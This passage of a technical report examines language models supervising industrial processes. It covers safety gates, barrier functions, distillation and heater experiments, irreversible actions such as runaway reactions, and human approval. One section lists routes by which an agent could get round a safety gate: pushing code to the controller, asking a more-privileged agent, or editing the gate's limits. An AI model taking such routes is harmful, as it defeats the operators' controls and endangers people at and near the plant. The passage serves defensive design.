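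A backup is useful only if the plant can still recover and the equipment still responds. In *OperAItor*, a damaged vent passes only a fifth of its normal flow, so the flow can be too low even when the safety logic orders the vent fully open. In four scenarios where the column's condenser lost most of its cooling, none of the agents' permitted actions worked when tested one at a time. Without agents, the safety system stopped the plant between 9 and 13 minutes after the first fault. No gate could have made the agents' proposals work in those scenarios, and stopping was the right result.

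The gate can also fail. The proof for the barrier function requires a permitted command at every step. If the gate crashes after approving an inflow of 0.03 m³/s, the inflow continues and the tank passes its limit in just over two minutes. Du and Chan similarly model a failed call to a language model by keeping the previous value in force. Keeping the previous value is dangerous for an inflow, so a watchdog should close the valve if the gate stops responding.

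The list of constraints also has to be complete. The tank's filter only prevents overflow. If the model proposes an inflow of zero, the filter passes it unchanged, because a falling level increases the margin to overflow. The tank is empty five minutes later, and the outlet pump may run dry. Preventing this requires a separate barrier function for the lower limit.

Finally, no command may reach the equipment except through the gate. The agent's account should only be able to send proposals to the gate, and only the gate should hold the credentials for writing to the PLC. This rules out less obvious routes, such as downloading new code to the controller, asking another agent with wider permissions, or changing the gate's own settings, for example by editing a 3.6 m limit to 6.3 m. *A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control Using Knowledge-Grounded LLM Agents* (2026) builds on the same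 separation, with a language model that plans but has no authority to execute. A plant can test this separation by switching off the gate, sending a command from the agent's account and confirming that nothing moves.

### Does a tight bound leave the model anything to do?

A gate that rejected every proposal would be perfectly safe but would make the model pointless. The technical report concedes that this is a fair objection to crude limits, but it is weaker against a bound that depends on the state of the plant. In the tank example, the filter cuts the model's proposed 0.05 m³/s to 0.03 m³/s when the level is 3.0 m. At 1.0 m, the margin is 2.6 m and the filter would permit up to about 0.063 m³/s, so the same proposal passes unchanged.

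A model can also do much of its useful work well inside the limits. *OperAItor*'s agents can start a standby pump when the main one fails. This can keep a plant running, and it is easy to bound because the pump is either on or off and engineers designed it to take over. Choosing the cheapest of several safe settings is also useful and easy to bound.

The objection still partly holds, because the most profitable setting is often right at a limit. For this reason, Skogestad's selectors hold a process at whichever constraint currently matters. Any margin that a gate keeps free costs the plant money, for example in tank space it has paid for and can't use. In Rosenthal's simulation, a product specification set exactly at a safety limit made one operating point unusable, and the suggested remedy was to aim slightly inside the limit.

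Engineers can often widen the model's operating range without trusting the model any further. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, observe that a Simplex design confines the untrusted controller to the region engineers can certify for the backup. They enlarge that region by calculating it for the current conditions and by choosing among several backups. Better hardware can also widen the range. If the tank's inlet valve closed in 5 seconds instead of 20, the last recoverable level would rise from 3.3 m to 3.525 m.

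In some plants, no bound will be both safe and loose enough for the model to be useful, perhaps because the process is poorly understood or a key quantity is hard to measure. The model can still advise an operator there. Widening the bound to make the model useful would remove the safety limit that alone made it acceptable to let the model write to the plant.

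## What experiments show when a model sets process targets

A gate can keep a plant safe without stopping the model from spoiling product. Whether a model should choose targets at all depends on whether the plant runs better with it than with conventional controllers alone. The most detailed comparison so far is Rosenthal's July 2026 study of a simulated distillation column, a tower that uses heat to separate a mixture into a lighter and a heavier liquid.

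### Four set-ups on one column

The column has to deliver a top product that is 99 percent light component and a bottom product that is only 1 percent. Almost any adjustment changes both purities, so two separate PID loops tend to disturb each other. Rosenthal ran the same column in four ways:

- PID controllers alone, with fixed purity targets.
- Model predictive control alone, also with fixed targets.
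- A language model on top of predictive control. Every five minutes DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a Chinese model with published weights, proposed new purity targets, and the predictive controller pursued them.
- The same arrangement behind the gate described earlier, which simulated each proposal before admitting it.

In the third set-up, the language model changes only the targets that predictive control follows. If the column performs worse than it would under predictive control alone, the model's changes to the targets are the cause.

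Rosenthal scored each one-hour run by its integrated absolute error:

integrated absolute error = sum of (distance from specification × time spent there)

If the top product is at 97 percent instead of 99 for ten minutes, the measure rises by 0.02 × 10 = 0.2. Being 20 percentage points off for one minute also adds 0.2, so the measure reflects spoiled product better than it reflects danger.

### Better at reaching a target, worse at holding it

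The main tests used 16 combinations of feed flow and feed composition away from normal operation. In half of the runs, the column started with settings that suited the normal feed and had to reach the specification. The language model reduced the error in these runs to 0.351 times that of predictive control alone, with an upper confidence limit of 0.361. In the other half, the column started on specification and the feed then changed. With the language model, the error in these runs was about 10 times that of predictive control alone, with an upper confidence limit of 16. Both ratios compare the 95th percentile of the errors, so they describe runs near the high end of the error range.

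A plausible reason for the split is that the predictive controller uses a linear model of the column, which is accurate near one operating point and gets worse further away. Far from that point, a language model that picks different targets on the way may help. Close to it, a supervisor usually does best to leave the targets alone.

The favourable result is weaker than it appears from the ratio. About 416 of the 800 runs in that half collapsed before finishing, and if the ratio covers only the runs that finished, it overstates the model's benefit. The errors were also large in absolute terms, at about 59 with the model and 162 without, although some error is unavoidable when a column starts off specification. Rosenthal did not test a predictive controller that uses a nonlinear model or one that adjusts itself to the operating point, which a control engineer would probably try first.

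At the normal operating point, the median errors looked like this:

| Change in the feed | PID alone | Predictive control alone | Language model over predictive control | Language model over PID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% more flow | 0.331 | 0.013 | 0.133 | 1.020 |
| 20% less flow | 0.304 | 0.021 | 0.198 | 0.549 |
| 10% more light component | 0.018 | 0.012 | 0.004 | 0.139 |
| 10% less light component | 0.018 | 0.006 | 0.013 | 0.147 |

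The language model improved on predictive control in one of four cases. The runs with a language model directly over the PID loops matter to companies that hope to save the cost of predictive control by adding a model to their existing loops. All of these runs finished, but after every disturbance the column performed worse than with the PID loops alone.

### A prompt with two readings

Much of the damage came from the prompt fault described earlier, which was fixed by adding one line. The original instruction to minimise the error did not make clear that "error" meant distance from the operator's specification. When the feed flow rose by 20 percent and the bottom product became less pure, the model sometimes took the lower purity as its target. The predictive controller then held the column there, the purity fell further, and the model lowered its target again.

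A similar drift occurred in 5 of 10 runs at a second operating point. The extra line stopped the drift at both points, and the median error fell from 6.40 to 0.126 at the first and from 2.41 to 0.100 at the second.

Nobody knows how much of the tenfold deficit was due to the prompt, because Rosenthal repeated only 30 runs with the new line, covering one disturbance at three operating points. The main results still use the old prompt because Rosenthal had committed to it in advance, which is good statistical practice. Rosenthal concludes that language models do not belong in steady regulation, but the data support only the conclusion that this model did badly at it with the old prompt.

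That is little reassurance for anyone running a plant, because the prompt looked reasonable and caused no such failure in ten runs at a third operating point. An engineer who had tested only at that point would have approved it.

### What the gate's interventions were

At the operating point with the most failures, the gate cut the 95th percentile of the error from 11.5 to 0.77. The median fell to 0.49, still about four times the median with the extra line in the prompt. The gate's advantage is that nobody had to know about the fault beforehand, but none of the runs that Rosenthal checked returned to specification within the hour.

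Across 200 gated runs, the gate blocked 590 of 1,839 proposals. Rosenthal sorts these blocks by effect and, separately, by cause. By effect:

- In 318 cases, the gate replaced a harmful off-specification target with the specification.
- In 221 cases, the model had proposed the specification, and the gate blocked it and then substituted the same specification.
- In 51 cases, the gate had no earlier accepted target to fall back on and the run ended.

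A single limit caused 534 of the same 590 blocks. The gate capped the top product's purity at 99 percent, which was also the specification. After a feed change, the predictive controller tended to settle 0.004 to 0.063 percentage points above that, so the gate rejected every proposal, including the correct one.

The 534 and the 318 overlap because there were only 590 blocks, so at least 262 of the harmful proposals (534 + 318 − 590) hit this one limit, which also blocked good proposals. In three of the five scenarios at the normal operating point, the gate blocked 11 of 12 proposals in every run and kept the specification in force, so the model had no influence after its first decision. The column often did better without the model's influence, and this accounted for most of the gate's improvement in control. After a 20 percent drop in feed flow, the median error was 0.061 with the gate and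 0.198 without it.

Rosenthal reports that the gate detected 100 percent of unsafe proposals, but warns that this is true by construction, because the gate's own simulation defines which proposals count as unsafe. A vendor could accurately describe the same data as "590 unsafe proposals blocked", but that would be badly misleading.

Fifty of the 51 abandoned runs came from the operating point that was unusable because the specification and limit overlapped. In the other run, oddly, the model's first proposal, 98 percent and 2 percent, failed the check even though nothing had disturbed the column.

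### A second model

Rosenthal repeated the main tests with NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Super, using the temperature screening mentioned earlier, 225 runs in normal operation, to choose the model's settings. At a sampling temperature of 1.0, the model became unstable without step-by-step reasoning, and turning reasoning on fixed this. For first proposals, Rosenthal chose a temperature of 0.3 with reasoning off, whereas DeepSeek's model had run at 1.0 with reasoning on.

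After disturbances, Nemotron's error was 1.7 to 2 times that of predictive control alone, which matches the earlier result in direction but not in size. Only 33 of the 800 runs that had to reach the specification from the wrong settings finished, too few to confirm that a language model helps there. Two other models could not keep to the required output format. Temperature and reasoning differed along with the model, so the experiments cannot show which of them explains the gap between a factor of 2 and a factor of 10.

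All of this comes from a single-author preprint about one simulated column, and the gate's simulator was an exact copy of the column the gate protected. In the study's favour, Rosenthal fixed the thresholds for success before running the model and published the predictions that failed, including the prediction that the gate would never intervene in normal operation.

### Heaters and a thermostat

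Vyas and Mercangöz gave a language model a harder job on a much smaller plant. In their two-heater experiment, the model set the heating power itself, with no PID loop underneath. They measured the average temperature error, which is the integrated absolute error divided by the length of the run:

| Controller | Physical heaters | Simulated heaters |
|---|---|---|
| PID | 0.76 | 0.21 |
| GPT-3.5 | 1.03 | 0.62 |
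| GPT-4o | not reported | 0.82 |
| GPT-4o mini | not reported | 1.29 |
| Llama 3.2 | not reported | 1.88 |
| Llama 3 8B | not reported | 2.12 |

According to the paper's abstract, the performance was similar to PID. That description is defensible for the physical heaters, where the error was 35 percent larger than PID's. In the simulation, which removed the variation between runs, the best model's error was about three times PID's.

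The mistakes were in elementary physics. In one case the model ignored heat losses, and in another it gave both heaters the same power although one was already hotter. Compared with the correct solution, a model's temperature forecast was 0.1 degrees too high after 3 seconds and 3.3 degrees too high after 30. The model chose power settings for 30 seconds at a time, so it relied on forecasts that were off by several times the error it was trying to remove. Ordinary software can calculate these temperatures exactly, and newer models can call it as a tool.

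In the same study, models had to plan a route from a fault state back to normal operation on a map of permitted transitions. GPT-4o always found a valid route within five corrections. A standard search algorithm always finds the shortest route, so this is evidence that the model can follow a map, but not that a plant needs a language model for this task.

In an experiment with a simulated oven, researchers wrote a thermostat's rule in plain English: switch the heater on below a lower limit, off above an upper one, and otherwise leave it as it was. A small local model read the temperature at each step and answered 0 or 1. It made the same decisions as a conventional program, and each switched the heater 20 times. When the researchers removed the instruction to leave the heater as it was, the number of switches rose to 58, which would wear out a real relay much sooner. The model followed its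 instructions in both cases, so the quality of the control depended on the rule. If the model gave an invalid answer, the system used a coded version of the same rule, which could have run the oven by itself.

### Faults that ordinary control cannot handle

None of these tasks draws on a language model's supposed ability to handle situations nobody programmed for. *Large reasoning models for abnormal situation management in safety-critical industrial processes* (Alhazmi, 2026) tested this ability on the Tennessee Eastman process, a widely used simulation of a chemical plant.

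In this design, ordinary software computes a summary when an alarm goes off and at regular intervals. The summary gives trends, the margin to each limit and the time until the plant would reach it. The model can test an action in a simulator first. It then names a cause and picks only one of five actions: change a setpoint within limits, switch on a protective function that engineers have already designed, run an approved procedure, do nothing, or shut down in an orderly way. Fixed checks can reject the choice, and no person is involved.

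There were 13 scenarios, each run three times with different measurement noise, which makes 39 episodes:

| Set-up | Episodes that stayed within all hard limits |
|---|---|
| Basic control alone | 24 of 39 |
| Conventional advanced control | 39 of 39 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, high reasoning effort | 39 of 39 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, low reasoning effort | 38 of 39 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 39 of 39 |
| GLM-5.2 | 37 of 39 |

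This is the best evidence so far for giving a model real authority. Two of Alhazmi's models did poorly in Rosenthal's tests. DeepSeek-V4-Flash did ten times worse than predictive control on the distillation column, and GLM-5.2 was one of two models that could not keep to the output format. The studies measure different things, since staying within limits is easier than staying close to a target. The job was also different, because Alhazmi's models did not have to rewrite the targets every five minutes and could choose to do nothing.

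Alhazmi also tested a fixed rule table with the same summary, actions and checks, and it kept the plant within its limits as well as the model did. The summary, the ready-made protective functions and the checks were therefore enough to prevent the shutdowns without a language model. The model was better at diagnosis. It identified the true cause at some point in all 15 dangerous episodes, while the rule table did so in 2. That helps whoever has to repair the plant, but a model can provide a diagnosis without authority to act on it.

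In the one failure with low reasoning effort, the model blamed a sticking valve when the real problem was the composition of the feed. The checks did not catch the mistake because every action the model took was permitted and passed the simulation, which did not include the real disturbance. The plant hit a limit and tripped. With more reasoning, the same model diagnosed the problem correctly and kept the plant running.

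Even if all 39 episodes in the test were independent, a perfect score would be compatible with a true failure rate of about 7 percent. Alhazmi also chose dangerous scenarios from which conventional control could recover, and counted an orderly shutdown as a failure. The test therefore rewards keeping the plant running and does not measure whether a model would recognise when to stop.

*From Detection to Action*, a follow-up to the heater study, examined fault recovery in a mixing unit and a stirred reactor, both only in simulation.

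### What has run on real plants

No published trial appears to have let a language model set process targets on a production plant. The closest systems either use a language model that is not allowed to set targets or let a different kind of AI set them.

*Deploying a Control-Logic LLM Assistant in Air-Gapped Power Plants* (Fu and Gabriel, 2026) describes an assistant at two gas power plants. Operators ask about the control logic in ordinary language, fixed software retrieves the relevant connections, and the model explains them. An early prototype used a vision model to reconstruct the logic from 6,979 pages of printouts, but only about half of the connections it reported were correct. The engineers then learned that the original design software could export the same information directly.

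Honeywell's Experion Operations Assistant uses language models to advise operators. According to Express Computer's *Honeywell launches AI-powered Experion Operations Assistant to enhance industrial control room decision-making*, Chevron and TotalEnergies tested it in live operations, where it predicted alarms 5 to 10 minutes ahead. WAM's *Borouge advances industry-first AI-powered autonomous operations* (2026) reports that a trial involving Honeywell at a petrochemical site in Abu Dhabi was a successful proof of concept for "autonomous operations" in live production, with potential efficiency gains of up to 20 percent. The article does not specify what the AI was allowed to change or whether a language model was involved, so the trial doesn't show how well language models set process targets.

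Other kinds of AI have gone further than language models. At Evonik's plants in Germany and Belgium, models that combine machine learning with the chemistry of the process recommend operating conditions. Chemical Processing's *Evonik Applies AI Models to Live C4 Plant Operations* reports 6 percent lower steam use in one distillation process, with operators reviewing each recommendation. At Aramco's Fadhili gas plant, agents trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error in a simulator) control part of the gas treatment directly. Engineer Live's *Autonomous control has reached a new milestone at Aramco’s Fadhili gas plant* reports 10 to 15 percent lower steam use there, with the plant's interlocks still in place.

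The longest record belongs to a distillation column at the Japanese company ENEOS Materials. Operators there had been adjusting two valves about every 15 minutes, because conventional control had never fully solved the problem. Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*, an article that the supplier Yokogawa sponsored, describes how the company handed the job over:

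1. Engineers built a simulator from plant data, trained the AI on it and sent it back for retraining if they could not explain its behaviour.
2. For six months, operators reviewed the AI's recommendations and typed in the ones they accepted.
3. In early 2022, the AI ran the column for 35 days within fixed limits. Nobody had to take over, and all product met its specification.
4. It then ran through a year of seasons, with temperature swings of about 40 °C, and has now been in routine use for more than four years.

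Steam use under the ENEOS controller was about 40 percent lower than under manual control. This result does not apply to language models, because the controller learned one task on one column, whereas a language model is a general system that reads text. The procedure would work just as well for a language model, but nobody seems to have published the results of trying it.

### The case for wider authority

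Models improve quickly, which is a good argument for giving them more authority. The heater study used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, and a year later a model that cost 7 cents per episode kept a simulated chemical plant within its limits every time. The tasks differ too much for a direct comparison, but a rule based on the failures of 2025 could soon be out of date.

Relying on operators also has risks. When something unusual happens, an operator who may be facing dozens of alarms now has to decide what to do, and nobody has proved that operators are stable controllers either. Alhazmi points out that badly handled abnormal situations are a leading contributor to process accidents. Shutting down is risky too, because accidents concentrate in shutdowns and restarts. A model that prevented unnecessary shutdowns could make a plant safer as well as cheaper to run.

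In their September 2026 survey, Du and Chan recommend using a language model only as a slow supervisor above a fast, certified controller. They say this reflects what engineers can currently prove, not a fundamental barrier. To move a model closer to the equipment, they think engineers would need models fast enough for the control loop, a verified policy or a certified filter around it, and a known limit on the model's errors. Even then, the guarantee would come from the filter or another certified component. Their theoretical argument therefore supports giving a model more of the control work, but not letting an unverified model replace the protection.

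The error limit is the hard part because a model can be as confident when it is wrong as when it is right, so engineers cannot infer its error rate from the probabilities it assigns. Du and Chan's most promising candidate is conformal prediction, a statistical method that uses a model's past errors to decide when the model should hand a decision to someone else. Its guarantee depends on new cases resembling the old ones, and in an emergency they may not.

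More simulations in which a model beats basic control would add little. A convincing trial would compare the model with the best conventional controller, a simple rule table and trained operators. None of these experiments includes operators, and the rule table has already matched a model once. The trial would also include cases in which the right decision is to shut down or change nothing, and cases with false readings, like those from the drifting sensor in RISE's kiln. The engineers who write the prompt should not see the test cases beforehand.

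It would also need many decisions. A model that sets targets every five minutes makes about 105,000 decisions a year, so an error rate of 1 in 1,000 would mean about 105 bad targets. A 39-episode test cannot detect a rate that low. Recording the model's recommendations for months without carrying them out could detect it at little risk, but would not show how the plant responds to the model's own actions. Showing that requires the later ENEOS steps, with a fixed model version and prompt, and new tests whenever either changes.

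As a sensible starting point, Rosenthal suggests letting predictive control run the column and using the language model only when operation is far from normal, with the gate checking every proposal. Nobody has tested that combination yet, even in simulation.

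## Which physical actions cannot be undone

A model's mistakes are often harder to correct than they look on a control screen, where almost every command has an opposite. An operator can close a valve after opening it, or lower a setpoint after raising it.

Even when someone can reverse a command by sending its opposite, the effect is reversible only if the available controls can return the plant to its previous state before harm occurs. If an agent opens the wrong valve and drains acid into a river, closing the valve takes seconds but does not remove the acid from the river.

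A plant passes the point of no return when the available controls can no longer bring it to a safe state. Where that point lies depends on which equipment is available as well as on the process. When a spare cooling pump is away for repair, the plant may be much closer to the point of no return, even though every temperature and pressure is the same as the day before.

### A reactor that heats itself

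Suppose a reactor runs at 80 °C, where its reaction produces 50 kW of heat. The heat doubles with every 10 °C, an approximate rule of thumb from HSE's *Chemical reaction hazards and the risk of thermal runaway*. At full power, the cooling system removes 2 kW for each degree above 40 °C:

heat produced (kW) = 50 × 2^((temperature − 80) ÷ 10)

heat removed at full cooling (kW) = 2 × (temperature − 40)

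| Temperature | Heat produced | Heat removed at full cooling | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 °C | 50 kW | 80 kW | 30 kW to spare |
| 85 °C | 71 kW | 90 kW | 19 kW to spare |
| 90 °C | 100 kW | 100 kW | None |
| 95 °C | 141 kW | 110 kW | 31 kW short |

At 85 °C, full cooling can still lower the reactor's temperature. At 90 °C, full cooling removes heat only as fast as the reaction produces it, and any further warming starts a runaway. Above 90 °C, the controller will still accept an operator's setpoint of 80 °C, but the temperature keeps rising because the cooling is already at full power.

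An operator may not notice the crossing, because the temperature looks almost flat on a trend display. If warming the reactor's contents by 1 °C takes 2,000 kJ, the temperature at 91 °C rises by only about 0.16 °C a minute under full cooling.

The point of no return can also change. Salim and Sharratt (2019) warn in *Chemical Reaction Safety Workshop* that dirt building up in a cooling system can bring a reactor to its critical point. If deposits cut the cooling in this example by a fifth, the balance point drops from 90 to about 85 °C. A gate with a fixed limit of 90 °C would then approve setpoints from which the reactor could not recover. Adding other controls, such as a way to dump the contents into a tank of cold liquid, would allow recovery from higher temperatures.

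### Small steps past the edge

Suppose a rate limit lets a model raise the setpoint by at most 5 °C at a time. The model proposes 85, then 90, then 95 °C. Each step obeys the limit, but the last takes the reactor past the point of no return. Longer waits between steps would only delay this.

To prevent it, the gate has to check the state each step would lead to. A maximum setpoint of 85 °C would stop the sequence after one step, with 19 kW of cooling to spare. A barrier function can also stop it by reducing the permitted step as the margin shrinks.

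Rosenthal's simulated distillation column shows how a sequence of harmless-looking steps can also prevent a return to the earlier state. In one case, the model let its purity targets drift and later proposed returning to the specification. The gate rejected the proposal and kept the drifted targets because the simulated return required a negative flow, which is physically impossible. The only loss was off-specification product.

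### Ten minutes at T2 Laboratories

The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *T2 Laboratories, Inc. Runaway Reaction* (2009) reconstructs an explosion at a small chemical company in Jacksonville, Florida, on 19 December 2007. The company was making its 175th batch of a petrol additive. The operator heated a mixture containing sodium metal and probably turned the heating off at about 149 °C, as the procedure specified, because the reaction was now producing its own heat. He probably started the cooling at about 182 °C, but the temperature kept rising. At 1:23 pm, he had a colleague phone the owners about a cooling problem. Ten minutes later the reactor burst, and the explosion killed four people and injured 32.

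Laboratory tests of the recipe found two reactions. The intended one appeared at about 177 °C. Above about 199 °C, the sodium also reacted with the solvent. This second reaction was much more violent, and in sealed test cells it raised the temperature by about 1,300 °C a minute. The procedure started the cooling only about 17 °C below the temperature at which the second reaction began.

The reactor had an emergency vent sealed by a disc set to burst at 400 pounds per square inch. The Board concluded that once the second reaction had begun, a vent of any size with that setting probably could not have saved the reactor. The existing vent would probably have been enough if its disc had burst at 75 pounds per square inch, because solvent would have boiled off during the first reaction and carried heat away.

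The operator had recognised a cooling problem ten minutes before the explosion, so the same diagnosis from a language model would have added little. He needed a remedy, but the site's backup water was not immediately available, and the current procedures no longer included the earlier instructions for a loss of cooling. By then, evacuation may have been the only useful action left.

Before heating began, staff could still have left the mixture cold. That was the time to confirm that the cooling worked and a second cooling supply was ready. But the company had not recognised the runaway hazard, even though its fifth batch had run away in 2004. In 2005 it made its batches a third larger. Many batches succeeded after that, but their success did not show how close each had come to a runaway.

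Full cooling can come too late to stop a runaway reaction. HSE's *Polymerisation runaway reaction, May 1992* describes an overheating batch that staff put on full cooling, but the reaction still ran away.

### The time budget

After a failure, someone or something has to detect it, decide what to do and act:

detection time + decision time + action time < time available

The usual measure of the time available to prevent harm is the process safety time, which runs from the failure to the harm if nothing is done. The first edition of IEC 61511, the International Electrotechnical Commission's standard for process plants (IEC, 2003), required that, for certain safety functions, the time to detect a fault and act be shorter than the time the hazard took to develop.

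In the example reactor, cooling has to return well before the process safety time runs out. If all cooling stops at 80 °C, the temperature reaches 90 °C after 4.8 minutes. If the vessel bursts at 150 °C, the process safety time is about 9.5 minutes, but cooling that returns after six minutes is too late. Salim and Sharratt call the 4.8-minute interval the "time of no return" and state that emergency cooling has to take effect within it.

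In Kenexis' *Functional Safety Podcast* (2025), a member of the IEC 61511 committee said that people often misuse the term, and that the committee had defined a separate maximum response time for equipment.

A PLC uses almost none of the time available to compute a response. In tests of an industrial controller, *AMORT-V1* (2026) recorded a slowest response of 317 microseconds over 210,000 cycles, against a deadline of 10 milliseconds. Some deadlines are shorter. The magnetic levitation system in *End-to-End Low-Level Neural Control of an Industrial-Grade 6D Magnetic Levitation System* (2025) must finish every cycle within 250 microseconds, and a single overrun counts as a fault.

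A language model takes much longer. *LLM-Powered Agentic AI for 5G/6G Networks* (2026) reports that a model with 30 to 70 billion parameters typically takes 200 milliseconds to several seconds to reply on one high-end graphics processor. Checks and revisions add to this time, which is why decisions in Vyas and Mercangöz's heater experiment took between 10.6 and 72.7 seconds.

*Determination of Alarm Safety Response Time* (Akintoye and Harrow, 2016) cites an industry guideline that allows an operator at least 20 to 30 minutes to respond to a safety alarm. This covers noticing the problem, understanding it, choosing a response and carrying it out, whereas the figures for PLCs and models cover only the decision. The guideline is a cautious design allowance, so many operators will act sooner.

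Suppose an alarm sounds when the reactor reaches 83 °C, 108 seconds after the cooling fails. A backup system needs another 60 seconds to start and provides no cooling until then. The time taken to decide determines how hot the reactor gets:

| Who or what decides | Time after the alarm | Temperature when backup cooling starts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| PLC | Under 0.01 seconds | 85.0 °C | Recovers |
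| Language model, average decision | 34 seconds | 86.2 °C | Recovers |
| Language model, slowest decision | 73 seconds | 87.8 °C | Recovers |
| Language model, two of the slowest decisions in a row | 145 seconds | 91.3 °C | Runs away |
| Operator who needs 20 minutes | 20 minutes | Never starts in time | Has already burst |

Some hazards take at least several minutes to develop but are still too fast for people. Akintoye and Harrow examined three hazards in a distillation unit, and all of them left well under the 20 to 30 minutes that operators need. If engineers know about such a hazard, they can program a PLC to respond, which is faster and easier to verify than a model. A model could help with a hazard that nobody foresaw, but nobody would have checked the right response beforehand, and there may be too little time to check the model's.

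Delay can also make a correct decision wrong. *Selective ROM Weight Storage for Responsive LLM Control on Edge Robots* (2026) reports that simulated robots completed about 88 percent of their tasks when decision delays were up to five times the baseline. At 20 times the baseline, they completed 28 percent, because objects had moved before the decisions arrived. In another simulation, a language model shared a processor with a motor controller, which then missed 74 percent of its deadlines. Faster memory for the model barely helped, because the model's long calculations still blocked the processor. A plant should therefore run its fast control and its language model on separate hardware.

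Detecting a problem can take up all the time available to stop it. According to HSE's *Explosion and fire at Shell, Stanlow. 20th March 1990*, operators were adjusting the temperature of an overheating reactor while their screen did not show its pressure. They learned of the pressure rise late, and the reactor ruptured. Six employees were injured, one of whom later died.

### When "off" is not safe

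A model or gate cannot always make equipment safe by stopping it. Many machines are safe once they stop, but IEC notes that in some situations a safe state exists only while something continuously controls the process.

In July 1976, operators at a chemical plant near Seveso, Italy, interrupted a batch for the weekend. *Batch Reactor Toxic Material Release* (Marsh, 2023) describes how they turned off the steam and stirrer and did not turn on the cooling water because they expected the reactor to cool by itself. Heat left in the reactor's jacket warmed the top layer of the unstirred liquid and started a slow decomposition. About seven hours later, the decomposition became a runaway reaction, and the reactor released a cloud containing dioxin, a highly toxic compound. Around 200 people developed skin lesions.

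Seven hours would have been long enough for a person or a language model to respond, if they had been monitoring the reactor and recognised the danger. The operators had left the process in a state that the plant's procedure prohibited, and nobody at the plant knew about the slow reactions. A gate that defaults to "stop" would have allowed the same mistake.

Even equipment without a running reaction can be dangerous after a shutdown. HSE warns that insulation can keep a powder drier hot long after the drier stops, and that leftover powder may then decompose.

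A glass furnace normally runs for years without a break, and turning it off can damage it. If the burners stay off too long, the molten glass hardens and the brick lining may crack as it cools. Relighting the burners does not repair the bricks. For a minor fault, the right response is usually to keep the furnace hot at reduced output while engineers investigate. A serious gas leak calls for shutting off the fuel at once, even if this damages the furnace, because people's safety matters more. Engineers therefore have to define the safe state separately for each hazard.

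### Losses that arrive without an alarm

Timber that dries too fast can crack, and lowering the heat or adding moisture will not close the cracks. Drying is slow enough that a person or model can have several days to correct it, but only if the problem is detected. In RISE's simulated kiln, a drifting sensor led to damaged timber without setting off an alarm. Measuring sample boards by hand at set times would limit how long the damage could continue.

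A batch release becomes harder to undo as the goods move, although the database command that changes the batch's status looks the same at every stage. While the goods are still in the warehouse, changing the status back to "quarantined" reverses the release. Once the truck has left, the company needs a recall, which may miss some packages. If a patient has already taken a contaminated medicine, a recall cannot undo that dose.

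Bypassing an alarm doesn't move any equipment and can be reversed in seconds, but a hazard may arise while the alarm is off. Suppose a tank reaches its overfill alarm level once every ten years on average. The chance of this happening during an eight-hour bypass is about 1 in 11,000. If someone forgets to restore the alarm for a year, the chance is nearly 1 in 10.

Akintoye and Harrow report that a failed level sensor at the Buncefield oil depot in Britain kept a high-level alarm from sounding. An independent switch then failed to stop the flow, and the tank overflowed and exploded. Those were equipment failures, but a bypass would have silenced the alarm too. Lundteigen (2026), in *Functional Safety*, states that when a safety function is out of service, other measures must compensate for it and staff must monitor those measures. An automatic time limit on every bypass would also help.

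These losses differ greatly in how much they matter:

| Action | Opposite command | What the opposite command cannot restore | Worst likely loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry timber too fast | Lower the heat | Cracked boards | Scrap |
| Turn off a glass furnace for too long | Relight the burners | The cracked lining | Equipment |
| Heat the reactor past 90 °C | Lower the setpoint | Control of the reaction | Injury |
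| Release a contaminated medicine | Quarantine the batch | Doses that patients have taken | Injury |
| Bypass a safety alarm | Restore the alarm | A warning missed during the bypass | Injury, if the alarm protects people |

A company can reasonably accept some risk of scrap in exchange for lower costs, and it can weigh the repair bill for a damaged furnace against the savings. It cannot treat injuries as an ordinary production cost. The grade also depends on whether a defect is detected, because a weakened board is scrap if the sawmill finds it but could injure someone if it ends up in a roof.

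### Which actions need a check beforehand

An action needs a prior check if a mistake could cause serious harm before anyone could detect and correct it. The cases above point to five groups:

- **Starting or accelerating a reaction that heats itself**, including by adding a reactant or catalyst. The check should confirm that cooling and its backup are available.
- **Moving a process closer to its point of no return.** The check should cover the state the plant will reach, whatever the size of the step.
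- **Stopping equipment that needs heat, cooling or stirring to stay safe.** The shutdown should follow a sequence that engineers have approved for that equipment and that stage of the process.
- **Letting material leave the plant's control**, for example by shipping a batch, draining a tank or venting a gas.
- **Disabling a protection.** A replacement measure should be in place first, with a fixed time for restoring the original.

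Lowering the steam-heated tank's setpoint from 80 to 78 °C normally belongs to none of these groups. If the product tolerates both temperatures and a reliable sensor tracks the result, a model can make the change and an operator can reverse it later.

A check can cause harm if it takes too long. In the example reactor, backup cooling has to take effect within three minutes of the alarm and takes one minute to start, which leaves two minutes for the decision. That is too little time to rely on a person's approval. Engineers should verify the cooling response when they design the plant and let fixed logic carry it out.

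## What human approval can and cannot do

Many actions leave a person enough time to check them, and the usual advice, including from CISA and its partner agencies, is to keep a human in the loop. TechTarget's *Connected workers are industrial AI's proving ground* calls the phrase overused and notes that vendors use it to suggest that people remain in control. It can refer to four quite different jobs:

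| Job | In the steam-heated tank example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Approving each action | An operator confirms every new setpoint before it takes effect | Requests may come faster than anyone can check them |
| Supervising with the power to stop | Setpoints take effect on their own, and an operator watches and can switch the model off | The harm may come before the operator notices |
| Handling exceptions | An operator decides only when the gate blocks a proposal or the model asks for help | The cases are rare and hard, and the operator has not been following them |
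| Setting the limits beforehand | An engineer decides that the model may choose between 75 and 82 °C | A wrong limit affects every later decision |

A plant can combine these jobs, but one does not replace another. An engineer who sets limits can take a week and ask colleagues, while an operator who approves actions may have less than a minute.

### What makes an approval count

An approval protects the plant only if the person would have refused a bad proposal. That takes four things:

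- **Time** to read the proposal, compare it with the state of the plant and decide.
- **Independent information.** If the approval screen shows only the reading from the drifting sensor that misled the model, the operator will probably agree with the model.
- **Competence** to judge what the action would do to this particular plant.
- **Freedom to refuse.** An operator who has to justify every rejection to a production manager, but no approvals, has less of this than the job description suggests.

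Under *Article 14* of the EU's AI Act, the people who oversee a high-risk system must be able to understand its capacities and limitations, monitor it for anomalies and interpret its output correctly. They must be able to disregard, override or reverse that output, and to stop the system so that it halts "in a safe state". They must also remain aware of automation bias, which the Act describes as a "possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying on the output".

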